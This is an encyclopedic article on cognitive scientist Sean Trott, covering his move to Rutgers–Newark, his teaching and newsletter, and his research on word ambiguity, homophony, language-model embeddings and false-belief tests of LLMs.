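# Sean Trott: a cognitive scientist of human language and language models

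## Career, teaching and newsletter

Sean Trott is a cognitive scientist who studies how people understand ambiguous language and how much of that understanding a computer can pick up from text alone. He is an assistant professor of psychology at Rutgers University–Newark, where he directs the Language, Cognition, and Computation Lab.

Trott moved from the University of California, San Diego, to Rutgers University in Newark around the turn of 2026. His CV of August 2025 listed a statistics course in San Diego for that autumn. His Newark lab opened in January 2026, and on 10 February RuCCS, the cognitive science centre at Rutgers, introduced him as an assistant professor in the Newark psychology department. Some web pages still place him at San Diego. His personal website listed his post there in February 2026, and the page of his old research group at UC San Diego lists him at Rutgers among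 its affiliates but at San Diego among its former students.

### Psycholinguistics, language models and model organisms

His field is psycholinguistics, the experimental study of how people produce, understand and learn language. Much of this research relies on small changes to a sentence. For example, most English speakers will finish "She likes her coffee with cream and" with "sugar", and would be startled to read "dog". In 1980 the psychologists Marta Kutas and Steven Hillyard used sentences like this to study how the brain responds to an unexpected word. Their work led to decades of research on a brain signal now called the N400.

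In *Could language models change language?*, Trott uses the coffee sentence for a different purpose, to explain how large language models (LLMs) work. An LLM is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict missing or upcoming words. During training, the network predicts the next word of a passage, compares its prediction with the actual word, and adjusts its internal values slightly to improve its predictions. Nobody gives it grammar rules or a definition of coffee. To write text, the trained model predicts a word, adds it to the passage, and predicts again.

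Language models may interest students of human language because, as Trott points out in *Should psycholinguists use LLMs as "model organisms"?*, psycholinguists have no animal to study for most of their questions, such as when children learn which words, or how a listener represents a word with several meanings. Biologists who want to record from single neurons generally cannot put electrodes into people's brains, so they use a model organism, a system studied because it may shed light on another. Rats work tolerably well for studying vision because they have a visual system too, but they have no detectable equivalent of language.

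He proposed in that 2023 post that LLMs could fill part of the gap, taking up a suggestion from a paper in the journal *Neurobiology of Language*. If a model trained only on text behaves as people do on some task, then text is in principle enough to produce that behaviour, although people may produce it in another way. Researchers can also record what every unit in a model does with a given sentence, disable some of the units and see what changes, which they cannot do with human volunteers.

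Trott lists many problems with comparing LLMs to humans. LLMs see far more text than any child hears, and of a different kind, mostly English. They receive words ready-made, whereas an infant has to find the words in a stream of sound. Companies also train some models further on human ratings of their answers, so those models have learned from more than text. Trott replies that psycholinguists already rely on an imperfect stand-in, the English-speaking university student. This is fair, but I don't think the two cases are quite alike, because a student is still human, even if an unrepresentative one, and it is an open question whether an LLM does the same kind of thing as a human at all.

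Looking inside a model also requires access to its weights, the numerical values it learned in training. Developers of open-weight models publish these values so that others can run and inspect the models, but the companies behind the best-known chatbots generally keep them private. In his July 2025 post *How I started studying large language models*, Trott explains that he has been moving away from closed systems such as GPT-4, partly because he wants to study internal mechanisms and partly because other researchers should be able to repeat his work. He prefers models whose training data are also public, a stricter requirement than open weights. He still sees a use for closed models when the question is about the product itself or how people use it.

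### From Berkeley to Newark

Trott earned his first degree, in cognitive science, at the University of California, Berkeley, where he studied from 2010 to 2014 and wrote an honours thesis under Terry Regier. He then spent two years as a research assistant at the International Computer Science Institute, where he built a system for understanding English within a restricted domain. His papers from that time, several of them with Jerome Feldman, are about machines that must act on what someone tells them. One, from 2016, is about recognising a speaker's intention and asking for clarification. The work drew on construction grammar, in which linguists describe explicitly how forms pair with meanings, whereas a language model learns language by predicting words.

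In 2016 Trott began a doctorate at UC San Diego with Benjamin Bergen, who works on meaning and comprehension. He arrived with an interest in how people work out what others mean, and turned to language models through his work on ambiguous words and the papers of Jeffrey Elman, a San Diego pioneer of neural networks. He says conversations in Bergen's lab with three younger students, James Michaelov, Cameron Jones and Tyler Chang, shaped much of the later direction of his work. All three have since graduated. Michaelov is a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford, Jones is an assistant professor at Stony Brook, and Chang is a research scientist at Google DeepMind. As of August 2025, Trott's CV listed nineteen journal articles, at least twelve of them co-authored with Bergen.

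Trott did two internships during his doctorate. At Classy, he analysed the text of charity campaigns and tried to predict which would succeed. At Google, from June to September 2019, he worked on non-literal language and tested BERT, an early language model, for signs of construal, the different ways wording can present the same situation. The Google work led to a paper with Tiago Torrent, Nancy Chang and Nathan Schneider at the 2020 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

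He finished his doctorate in 2022 and stayed in San Diego as an assistant teaching professor, with a joint appointment in cognitive science and computational social science. In 2025 he shared a grant from the Kavli Institute for Brain and Mind to study whether brains and artificial networks have a common code for meaning. His partners included Pamela Rivière, who was then a postdoc in Bergen's lab and is now a postdoc in the psychology department at Newark. She is his most frequent collaborator on his recent work about what happens inside language models.

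The Newark lab has five lines of research. Two continue the San Diego work on reasoning about other people's beliefs and on ambiguous words. A third is about what bodily experience adds to concepts also learned through language. The other two are about how to measure LLMs soundly and how people form expectations of what LLMs can do. In his new post, Trott also has doctoral students. In *Join the Lab*, he invites applications through the university's psychology programme, though he has no money of his own for postdoctoral positions.

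### Teaching

Trott taught as a doctoral student, before he held a teaching post. He assisted on eleven courses, including "Cyborgs Now and in the Future", and led a summer statistics course in 2020 and 2021. His department nominated him for a teaching award in 2021.

As lead instructor at San Diego, he taught nine different courses. He marks six of them on his CV as ones he created or entirely rethought.

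| Course | When he led it | New or rethought |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction to Statistical Analysis | Summer 2020, summer 2021 | No |
| Language | Spring 2022, winter 2023, spring 2024 | No |
| Introduction to Research Methods | Spring 2023 | No |
| Introductory Programming for Computational Social Science | Fall 2022, fall 2023 | Yes |
| Data and Model Programming for Computational Social Science | Winter 2023, winter 2024 | Yes |
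| Language Comprehension | Fall 2023 | Yes |
| Large Language Models and Cognitive Science | Winter 2024, spring 2025 | Yes |
| Advanced Programming for Computational Social Science | Spring 2024, spring 2025 | Yes |
| Statistical Methods for Computational Social Science | Fall 2025 | Yes |

Most of the new material covered subjects other than language. The three programming courses teach computational social science, which uses programming and large bodies of data to study social questions, and they progress from the basics through modelling to advanced work. "Large Language Models and Cognitive Science" is the course closest to his research. He first taught it in early 2024, a little over a year after the release of ChatGPT. That January he also gave a guest lecture in the department's introductory course on whether language models know what people know, a question he had just published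 on.

### The Counterfactual

Trott also writes a newsletter, *The Counterfactual*, which probably began in 2022. The sample post he offers new readers, on whether language models could change language, discusses GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2 as current systems, does not mention ChatGPT, and is not on the list of posts for 2023.

The newsletter's name comes from a habit Trott calls thinking with baselines, which means asking what a claim or number should be compared with and what might have happened otherwise. He does much the same in his research when he compares people with a model trained only on text.

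Trott set himself a target of at least three posts a month but has fallen short, with 23 in 2023 and 28 in 2025. His topics vary widely. In 2023 he wrote twice about cultured meat and once about taking turns on Zoom, as well as about experiments on GPT-4. About half of the 2025 posts concern language models. His other topics that year included lower back pain (twice), whether cooking made us human, and why some words sound like what they mean. Late in 2025 he published one post on how opaque language models are even to the people who build them, and another on the null hypothesis in statistics.

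Trott (2025) explains in *Counterfactual poll* that paying subscribers help choose the newsletter's subjects by voting on candidate topics. Some are explainers, and others are small empirical projects for which he collects new data. Earlier votes led to a guide to becoming an "LLM-ologist", his word for someone who studies LLMs scientifically, and a review of models that handle images as well as text. The summer 2025 vote was a tie between an explainer on efficient models and a survey of research on models' inner workings, and the post on efficiency appeared in September.

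Trott wrote his fullest introduction to language models with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist with a master's degree in computer science. They published the long explainer in Lee's newsletter, *Understanding AI*, on 27 July 2023. *Large language models, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* starts with how a model represents a word, as a long list of numbers that works rather like coordinates on a map. Words with similar meanings get nearby coordinates, so "cat" lies close to "kitten".

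A single fixed list of numbers for each word doesn't handle ambiguity well. Trott's examples of ambiguous words reflect his interests. They include "bank", which can mean a financial institution or the side of a river, and "magazine", which can mean the object one picks up or the company one works for. An LLM therefore computes a new list for the word in each sentence, called a contextualized embedding. The lists for the two senses of "magazine" are more alike than those for "bank".

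The model computes these lists in layers, 96 of them in the largest version of GPT-3, and each layer has two steps. In the attention step, components called attention heads determine how much each word draws on other words in the text. In "John wants his bank to cash the", one head might match "his" with "John" and copy information from one to the other. The feed-forward step then processes each word separately and adds information the model learned in training.

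Researchers at Brown University had demonstrated this division of labour in GPT-2, an older model. When asked for the capital of Poland, a 24-layer version reached the answer "Warsaw" at layer 20. The answer disappeared when the researchers disabled the feed-forward step responsible. It returned when they added the sentence "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" to the prompt, presumably because attention heads could then copy the word from there.

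Training sets all the values these steps depend on, and GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. Lee and Trott ask the reader to imagine a shower with 50,257 taps, one for each word, and a maze of pipes behind them. Whenever water comes out of the wrong tap, a team of squirrels runs back along the pipes and adjusts every valve a little. This process requires a lot of text. Lee and Trott estimate that GPT-3 was trained on about 500 billion words, while a child encounters roughly 100 million by age ten. In his post on model organisms earlier that year, Trott had put the child's figure at only 10 million. By either estimate, GPT-3 was trained on thousands of times more words than a child encounters.

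Lee and Trott acknowledge that people understand little of the result. Their main example is a Redwood Research study of how GPT-2 continues the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model predicts "Mary", and the team traced this to nine attention heads. Two mark the second "John" as a repeat, four use that mark to stop the name from being copied, and three copy "Mary" into place. Explaining this took five researchers 25 pages, and they still had not explained why GPT-2 expected a name there at all.

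## Ambiguity, indirect requests and word meaning

Someone who says "It's cold in here" may be remarking on the temperature or asking a listener to turn on the heater. Linguists call the second use an indirect request. Trott began his doctorate wanting to know how listeners work out what a speaker means when the words are ambiguous.

Listeners may understand indirect requests by reasoning about what the speaker knows and wants, which psychologists call mentalizing. Trott's *Selected Publications* lists a 2018 paper with Bergen whose title gives its result, "Individual Differences in Mentalizing Capacity Predict Indirect Request Comprehension". A link between the two abilities doesn't prove that listeners mentalize to understand indirect requests. In 2020, the pair published another paper on when listeners mentalize.

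Tone of voice may also help listeners recognize an indirect request. In 2022 Trott, Bergen, Victor Ferreira and two other colleagues published a study of the role of prosody, the melody and timing of speech, in distinguishing indirect requests from other remarks in English. Trott has since studied the same question in French with N. Ruytenbeek. In their 2025 paper, they examine whether prosody conveys a speaker's intent directly or only by marking a contrast.

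### Why languages reuse word forms

Single words can be ambiguous too. Homophones are words that sound the same but have different meanings, like "steak" and "stake". *Why do human languages have homophones?*, Trott's summary of his and Bergen's 2020 paper of the same name, explains why they are a puzzle. If languages adapt to their users' needs, words that are easily misunderstood should be a handicap. Noam Chomsky has cited ambiguity as a sign that language is not well designed for communication.

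In 2012 the cognitive scientists Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson argued the opposite. Context usually makes the meaning clear, so a language can reuse word forms that are short and easy to say. They found that these forms have the most homophones in English, German and Dutch.

Trott and Bergen suspected that chance might produce the same pattern. There are few possible short words, and fewer still because every language restricts which sounds can follow which, so two short words are more likely to sound the same than two long ones. To find out how many homophones chance alone would produce, they trained simple statistical models on the sound sequences of English, Dutch, German, French and Japanese, one model per language. They then used each model to generate ten artificial vocabularies with the same spread of word lengths as the real one, without favoring or avoiding homophones.

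The artificial vocabularies were more ambiguous than the real ones. Some word forms in artificial Dutch had over 100 homophones, while no real Dutch form has more than three or four. The gap was less uniform on other measures. In Trott's doctoral dissertation, *Ambiguity in the Mind and the Lexicon* (2022), the artificial vocabularies average more homophones per form for every language but Japanese. Trott and Bergen concluded that languages don't need a pressure to reuse good forms, and may even have a pressure against overloading them. Caplan, Kodner and Yang reached similar results in the same year as Trott and Bergen's study, using a slightly different method.

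In *On Homophony and Rényi Entropy* (2021), Tiago Pimentel and colleagues replied with a new measure of homophony and objected that the statistical model overfits, meaning it fits the words it was trained on too closely. After correcting for this, they found no clear pressure in either direction. Both sides therefore reject the need for a pressure in favour of homophones, but the evidence for a pressure against them is weaker than the 2020 paper suggested.

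The linguist George Zipf described in the 1940s how frequent words tend to have more meanings. He saw this as a compromise between speakers, who would gain from using a few easy words for everything, and listeners, who would gain from having a separate word for each meaning. In *Languages are efficient, but for whom?*, Trott and Bergen (2022) examined which side real languages favour, adding Mandarin to the original five languages.

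This time they kept the real words and calculated how many homophones each would have if meanings were distributed among words of the same length solely according to how typical their sound sequences are. English has 7,706 meanings for its one-syllable forms. The form shared by "steak" and "stake" would get about 0.0009 of them, or 6.94 meanings. The first meaning doesn't count as a homophone, so the expected number of homophones is 5.94. The dictionary they used has three entries for the form, which makes two homophones, 3.94 fewer than expected.

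In all six languages, the shortfall grew with frequency. Each tenfold increase in a word's frequency was associated with about half a homophone fewer relative to the baseline in English, and nearly two fewer in Dutch. Frequent words still have more meanings than rare ones, as Zipf found, but not as many as their sounds would predict. Trott and Bergen take this as a sign that languages favour listeners, who would otherwise have to resolve ambiguities constantly. They acknowledged that overfitting was a valid concern, repeated the analysis with a neural network less prone to it, and got the same result.

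Trott and Bergen infer the benefit to listeners from a statistical gap. Their inference assumes that typical sound sequences help speakers and listeners equally, for which they cite studies of both speaking and listening. Four of the six languages they analyzed are Indo-European. The analysis also leaves out words with several related meanings, which are far more common than words with unrelated meanings and may be easier to learn.

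### Dictionary entries or cues

Linguists call a word with unrelated meanings, such as "bank", a homonym. A word with related meanings, such as "lamb" (the animal or its meat), is a polyseme. By one estimate, about 7% of English words are homonyms and as many as 84% are polysemes.

Psychologists traditionally likened the mind's store of words to a dictionary. Homonyms pose little problem for this picture, because "bank" can have two entries. Theorists disagree about polysemes. On the sense enumeration view, "lamb" also has two entries, one for the animal and one for the meat. On the core representation view, it has one entry, and people derive the other meaning from it by a rule such as "animal for meat".

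Neither view fits all the evidence. People recognise homonyms more slowly than polysemes, which is odd if the mind stores both in the same way. But they also treat related meanings as partly separate. In a 2001 memory experiment by Klein and Murphy, people who had seen "wrapping paper" were worse at recognising "paper" in "liberal paper" than in "shredded paper". A core theorist can reply that applying the rule takes effort, but rules are harder to find for some pairs, such as "pen cap" and "baseball cap".

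Jeffrey Elman, the San Diego neural network pioneer, rejected the idea of a mental dictionary altogether. He pointed to how much people know about words and how quickly they use that knowledge. Readers immediately notice the problem with "Susan used the scissors to cut the expensive wood". They expect a lifeguard to save lives, but readily accept that he saved money in a story about him shopping. A dictionary that held all this knowledge would need an entry for every combination of tool, actor and object.

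Elman proposed that a word is a cue that shifts the mind from one state to another. His model was a simple recurrent network, a neural network that reads one word at a time and combines each with its own previous state. "Runs" puts the network in a different state after "cheetah" than after "toddler" or "clock". Similar uses of a word produce similar states, so a group of these states works rather like a dictionary sense, although the network contains no list of senses.

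Trott read Elman's 2009 paper early in his doctorate. He recalls finding the idea so elegant that he wondered why nobody was working on it, though he adds that people were. The best-known computer representations of meaning at the time, such as word2vec, gave "bank" the same list of numbers in every sentence, so he could not use them to test Elman's idea. Trott and his labmates began to experiment with recurrent networks. Then two language models appeared, ELMo and BERT, which produce a contextualized embedding for each use of a word. They provided a continuous space of meanings like the one Elman had described, learned entirely from text, which Trott could compare with people's judgments. He later used the same approach to study how far text alone could account for other abilities.

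### Comparing embeddings with human judgments

The comparison required human data, which *RAW-C* (Trott and Bergen, 2021) supplied for 112 ambiguous English words, 38 homonyms and 74 polysemes. Each word appears in four short sentences, two for each meaning, that usually differ by a single word. For "bat", they are "He saw a fruit bat", "He saw a furry bat", "He saw a wooden bat" and "He saw a baseball bat". The four sentences make six pairs per word, or 672 pairs in all.

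Seventy-seven students rated how related the two uses of the word were, from 0 for "totally unrelated" to 4 for "same meaning". The students largely agreed. On average, one student's ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with the mean of everyone else's. Pairs with the same meaning had a median rating of 4. Where the meanings differed, the median was 2 for polysemes and 0 for homonyms.

Trott and Bergen then ran the sentences through BERT and ELMo and measured how far apart the two embeddings of the word were in each pair. They used cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers a and b:

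distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Two lists that point in the same direction have a distance of 0, and the distance grows as they diverge. Pairs with smaller distances tended to have higher ratings, as they would if the models resembled people. The correlation with the ratings was −0.58 for BERT's distances and −0.53 for ELMo's, both much weaker than the agreement between people. The two models together explained 37% of the variation in average ratings. Whether a dictionary lists the two uses as one sense, as related senses or as separate words explained 66% on its own.

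The models underestimated how related people find two uses of the same sense, such as "fruit bat" and "furry bat", and overestimated how related people find the two senses of a homonym, such as "fruit bat" and "baseball bat". People seem to group uses of a word by sense, and the models' embeddings did this less.

Rivière, Beatty-Martínez and Trott (2024), in *Evaluating Contextualized Representations of (Spanish) Ambiguous Words*, found similar results in Spanish. Their dataset covers 102 Spanish nouns in 812 sentence pairs, such as "aceite de oliva" (olive oil) and "aceite de motor" (motor oil). They kept the ratings of 131 native speakers, mostly from Mexico, Spain and Chile. These raters agreed with each other about as much as the English raters did (0.77). BETO, a Spanish version of BERT, scored 0.61, which would put it in roughly the bottom 5% of the human raters. All twelve models they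 tested erred in the same two directions.

Larger models generally did better in Spanish. The models also predicted the ratings better when each sentence ended in a full stop, although the human raters had seen the sentences without one.

### Categorical and continuous meaning

Ratings are imperfect evidence about the mind because a person asked whether two uses of "lamb" mean the same thing may consult a mental dictionary that plays no part in ordinary reading. Trott and Bergen therefore measured how quickly people understand a word. They published the work in *Psychological Review* in 2023 as "Word meaning is both categorical and continuous", and an earlier version is a chapter of Trott's dissertation.

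Participants read sentences one at a time and pressed a key to indicate whether each made sense. A person might read "They liked the marinated lamb" and then either "They liked the roasted lamb" or "They liked the friendly lamb". Both later sentences make sense, but the second switches the meaning of "lamb" from meat to animal. If the mind stores "lamb" as dictionary senses, that switch should slow people down, but small differences between contexts within a sense should not. On a strict reading of Elman, only the distance between the contexts should matter, and switching senses should have no additional effect. Trott and Bergen also considered two hybrid theories, in which meanings lie in a continuous space that sense categories distort. They used BERT to measure the distance between contexts.

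| Theory | Distance between contexts matters | Change of sense matters | Change of sense matters more for homonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense enumeration | No | Yes | No |
| Core representation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Continuous space only | Yes | No | No |
| Hybrid | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hybrid with two kinds of ambiguity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Result** | **Yes, for speed** | **Yes** | **Not detected** |

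The first experiment had 180 participants and used 104 of the RAW-C words. People judged the second sentence correctly 89.3% of the time when the sense stayed the same and 79.9% when it changed. Their average response time rose from 1,068 to 1,159 milliseconds. The change of sense still made a difference when Trott and Bergen controlled for BERT's distances, which counts against a purely continuous account. Greater distance also slowed responses when Trott and Bergen controlled for the change of sense, which counts against both dictionary theories. But distance had no detectable effect on accuracy.

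People were less accurate on sentences containing homonyms even on first reading, before any switch of meaning, so those sentences may have been harder to begin with. Trott and Bergen repeated the experiment with 187 people, adjusting for how hard each sentence was on its own, and the main results held. People were slower when two uses of a word were further apart, even if both had the same sense, so a sense appears to bring its uses closer together without making them identical.

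They favour the simpler hybrid theory, though they acknowledge that failing to detect a special effect of homonyms doesn't rule one out. The case for categories also depends on BERT. If BERT's distances are a poor measure of how contexts differ, a change of sense may look important partly because it captures differences that BERT misses. A check with ELMo helps only a little, since ELMo predicted human ratings less well than BERT did.

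### Inside small language models

More recently, Trott has studied how a model separates the meanings of an ambiguous word. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for the attention heads responsible. They used Pythia, a family of open-weight models trained on the same text. Its developers published checkpoints, copies of each model saved at intervals during training, so researchers can see how an ability develops.

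Pythia models draw only on earlier words, so Rivière and Trott kept the 504 RAW-C pairs with ambiguous nouns, where the clue to the meaning comes before the noun, as in "marinated lamb". The smallest model they tested, with 14 million parameters, explained 15% of the variation in human ratings. The 410-million-parameter model explained 52%, and the best, with 6.9 billion, explained 60%. The figure for agreement between people was 64%. These results bear on the 2023 theory because the better a model's distances match human judgments, the less is left for separate sense categories to explain. They don't settle the matter, since they cover ratings of nouns and not response times.

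The ability appeared suddenly, with jumps in performance around training steps 1,000 and 2,000. The 14M model was close to its final score after about 1.4% of its training. In that model, attention heads 1 and 2 in the third of six layers began to use the clue at about the same time.

An attention head that links "lamb" to "marinated" might only be linking every word to the one before it. Rivière and Trott checked this in three ways. They compared each head's attention to the clue to the noun's meaning with its attention to preceding words in general, and found that both heads attended more to the clue at some point in training. They then moved the clue away from the noun, as in "friendly sort of lamb". Head 1 still attended to "friendly", but head 2 attended to "of" instead. Finally, they used verbs as clues, as in "He swung the bat", and nouns, as in "The pond was drained". For these sentences,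 the 14M model mostly used other heads. The 410M model had several heads that attended to the clue regardless of its position or part of speech.

Attention to a clue doesn't prove that the model uses it, so Rivière and Trott disabled the heads by either zeroing the values that direct their attention or resetting those values to their state at the start of training. For comparison, they did the same to other heads in the same layers. In the 14M model, zeroing the two heads removed about 21 percentage points more of the original score than zeroing the comparison heads. Head 1 mattered more early in training and head 2 later, which they call "passing the baton".

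Disabling the six most promising heads in the 410M model caused an extra loss of under one percentage point on average, and none in the layer that best matched human ratings. This model has 384 heads to the smaller one's 24, so other heads may be able to perform the same function. The model can therefore most easily do without the heads that look most like general detectors of meaning, at least on the original sentences, which are the only ones with human ratings to test against.

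Rivière and Trott also examined nine more training runs of the 14M model. The key heads emerged at about the same time, but in roughly half of the runs they were in the fourth layer, which shows the risk of generalising from one model. It is also unclear whether these heads are specific to ambiguity. They may link any noun to its modifier, so Rivière and Trott suggest testing them on "marinated pork", where there is no second meaning to rule out.

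## What text alone can teach about beliefs and the senses

The Pythia models learned to separate the meanings of "lamb" from text alone. Trott has also asked whether text alone can teach the ability to know what someone else believes, which seems to need more than text. Psychologists disagree about where people get this ability. People may be born with part of it, and may also learn it from dealing with others or from language. Children hear verbs such as "know" and "believe", and sentences such as "Mary thought that Fred went to the movies", which can be true even if Fred stayed at home.

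Nobody can raise a child on language alone, but an LLM comes close to learning that way. It has no body or social life, and its designers do not build in any idea of other minds. In *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) therefore used GPT-3 as a distributional baseline, a measure of how far the statistics of text alone can account for human behaviour on a task. If the model matches people, text could in principle be enough to produce the ability, which weakens the claim that an innate faculty or social experience is necessary. If it falls short, people presumably use something the model lacks.

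If a language model matched people at reasoning about beliefs, that would not show that people learn the ability from text. The people who wrote the text may have relied on an innate ability to reason about beliefs, and the model may have learned to imitate the results. Even if people do learn about beliefs from language, they may not do it by predicting the next word.

### The false belief task

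Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what others believe, want or know. Its best-known test is the false belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. A child hears a story in which a character puts an object somewhere and leaves, and someone else then moves it. The child has to say where the character will look for the object.

Trott's team wrote new stories of this kind, so that they could not have been in GPT-3's training data. In one, David and Marta buy wine for a party and David puts it in the garage. While he is out getting snacks, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. David comes home and wants to set out the wine. The story ends with "David thinks the wine is in the", and the reader supplies the next word, which should be "garage". In a second version, David is there when Marta moves the wine, so the answer should be "fridge". Without this version, a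 model could answer every story correctly by always naming the first location.

The team wrote 12 scenarios in 16 versions each, for a total of 192 passages. Every passage mentions both locations twice, and the versions differ in which location comes first and which comes last. Half the passages end with "thinks", and half end with an action, such as "goes to get the book from the".

People answer with a word. For a model, the researchers read off the probabilities it gives to the two locations and compare them:

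log odds = log p(start location) − log p(end location)

A positive number means the model gives the original location a higher probability than the new one, and a negative number means the reverse. The two models in the table and their probabilities are invented. Each model's probabilities add up to less than 1 because the model also gives some probability to other words.

| Model and story | "garage" | "fridge" | Log odds | Right answer? |
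|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, David absent | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.10 | Yes |
| Model A, David present | 0.10 | 0.40 | −1.39 | Yes |
| Model B, David absent | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.10 | Yes |
| Model B, David present | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.69 | No |

Model B always prefers "garage", so it is right only half the time. But its log odds still fall when David sees the wine move. If they fell reliably across all the stories, the researchers would call the model sensitive to what the character knows, despite its chance-level accuracy.

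### From GPT-3 to 41 open-weight models

GPT-3 was sensitive in this sense and chose the right location 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people. Trott and his co-authors concluded that exposure to language may explain part of how people come to reason about beliefs, but that something else must explain the rest. The study was published in *Cognitive Science* in July 2023.

The human accuracy figure depends on which participants are counted. The team paid 1,156 people online to read one passage each, then asked them where the object had been at the start and at the end. It excluded the 513 who got at least one of these questions wrong, along with a few others, leaving 613. If it had kept everyone who named one of the two locations, human accuracy would have been 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3's. The exclusions are defensible because the team had set the rules in advance and most of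 the wrong answers named neither location, which suggests that those people had not read the story. But the eight-point gap seems less convincing because it depends on removing almost half the participants.

It was also unclear how much of what GPT-3 had learned came from text alone. OpenAI had further trained the version in the main test to follow instructions, and the largest version without that training scored only 60.4%.

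OpenAI has since withdrawn the model, so nobody can repeat the test on it. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave the same 192 passages to 41 open-weight models from five families and compared their answers with those of the same 613 people. Fourteen of the models were sensitive to what the character knew. The best scored 74.5%, the same as GPT-3, and the average was 56.4%, not far above chance. One of the best was a version of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training). It had no extra training in following instructions, which largely removes the doubt about GPT-3.

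Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters, but the researchers found no detectable effect of the amount of training text after controlling for size. However, the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 did worse than the 13-billion-parameter version. The team also ran seven more models, most with 70 billion parameters or more. All seven were sensitive, but the best reached only 73.4%. Curiously, the best models all stopped at about three-quarters accuracy despite their differences, which may be partly due to the twelve scenarios.

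To test whether any model accounted for the whole human effect, Trott and colleagues predicted each person's answer from the model's log odds and the wording of the story. They then added whether the character had seen the object move. This improved the predictions for every model, so no model's log odds captured everything that people take from the story.

The models were also trained on far more text than any person encounters. This makes their shortfall more striking, because people do better with much less. It also makes their partial success harder to apply to children, who could never learn from that much text. A larger network might need less text, though, and by one estimate the adult human cortex has about 850 times as many connections as GPT-3 has parameters.

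The last words of the story also affected GPT-3's answers. It leaned towards the original location after "thinks" and towards the new one after "goes to get". The team reported this in 2023 without following it up, but in 2026 they looked for the same tendency in people and found it. One explanation from linguistics is that someone who says "John thinks the book is in the box" isn't claiming that it is there, and may even be hinting that it isn't.

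The effect of "thinks" on people was at the 49th percentile of its effect on the 41 models, whereas the effect of the character's knowledge was larger in people than in any model. People could therefore, in principle, learn the hint in "thinks" from text alone. The researchers suggest that the hint is a fact about how people use one word, which a model can learn from many examples, while the main task requires keeping track of who saw what. The exact percentile means little, because the effect was stronger in larger models and a sample with more of them would have ranked people lower. Still, the result is an example of what Trott hopes to get from model organisms, because a quirk in a model suggested something to look for in people. A new experiment would test it better than answers collected for another purpose.

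### The dispute over theory of mind

In early 2023, between the first version of the GPT-3 study and its publication, Michal Kosinski argued that theory of mind may have emerged in LLMs without anyone intending it. He found that GPT-3.5 did as well as nine-year-olds on standard stories. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and cannot see inside. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability to the correct answer, that she believes the bag holds chocolate.

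In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed the story so that Sam should no longer be fooled, but the model gave nearly the same answer.

| Change to the story | Probability that Sam believes "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend has told her it holds popcorn, and she believes the friend | 97% |
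| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

He did the same with a story in which Mark moves John's cat from a basket to a box. When asked where Mark thinks the cat is, the model gave 99% to the basket, although Mark had moved the cat himself. In the transparent-bag story, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that Sam was looking forward to popcorn, but an accidental double space in an earlier version of the prompt had changed the answer to chocolate.

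Ullman holds that such failures should outweigh a high average. If a machine gets a hundred simple multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers, and nobody would say it is 99% of the way to multiplying. Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, also found that small changes disrupted the models' performance. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do sums but was reacting to the people who questioned him.

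A model can't do well on Trott's stories with the simplest shortcut, which is to always name the original location. But all twelve scenarios have the same structure, and a model could have learned a subtler pattern that fits it. The 2026 study acknowledges this and calls for testing a wider range of situations.

A model can also fail on one of these stories for reasons that have little to do with beliefs. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-container story a little at a time to see where models went wrong. The models had often missed the common-sense step that someone who sees a transparent container knows what is in it.

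Kosinski had argued that either the tests are valid and LLMs have a theory of mind, or LLMs have none and psychologists need to rethink the tests they use on children. Trott and colleagues call the first position the "duck test" view. It holds that whatever behaves as if it reasons about beliefs does reason about them, and that GPT-3 has a weaker form of the human ability. Scientists already credit infants and apes with such reasoning on similar evidence. Trott and colleagues call the second position "axiomatic rejection". It holds that a program without a body or a social life cannot reason about beliefs, so a good score only shows that the test is faulty. No experiment could change the mind of someone who holds this view. Ullman rejects Kosinski's dilemma, arguing that a test can be valid for people and not for machines because people judge intelligence partly by the process behind the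 behaviour.

Trott and his co-authors took no side but borrowed a proposal from the philosopher Marta Halina, who had written about the same dispute over chimpanzees. A chimpanzee that reacts to another's closed eyes may only have learned a rule about eyes. If it reacts the same way to a turned head and to a screen that blocks the other's view, it more likely understands that the other cannot see. By the same reasoning, an LLM should have to pass many different tests before anyone credits it with reasoning about beliefs.

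The false belief task needs to be used alongside other tests. Critics say it is too narrow, because it leaves out emotions and intentions, and too broad, because it also requires skills such as self-control. People's scores on different theory of mind tests often correlate poorly, so it is unclear whether the tests measure one ability.

In *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on EPITOME*, Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024) gave people and five LLMs EPITOME, a set of six tests that cover beliefs, emotions and what speakers mean. The models matched people on several tests but made systematic errors on others, especially where they had to work out what a speaker meant from what the speaker knew or wanted. Trott had begun his doctorate with this problem. Jones, Trott and Bergen interpret the uneven results as a sign that human-level theory of mind may take more than the statistics of text.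 Uneven results would also be expected if the tests measure several loosely related skills.

None of these studies covers the strongest current systems. The 2026 study excluded closed models because their makers disclose too little about how they train and run them to allow a fair test of what text alone can teach. Trott and his colleagues thought such models could plausibly do better, and other researchers' results support this.

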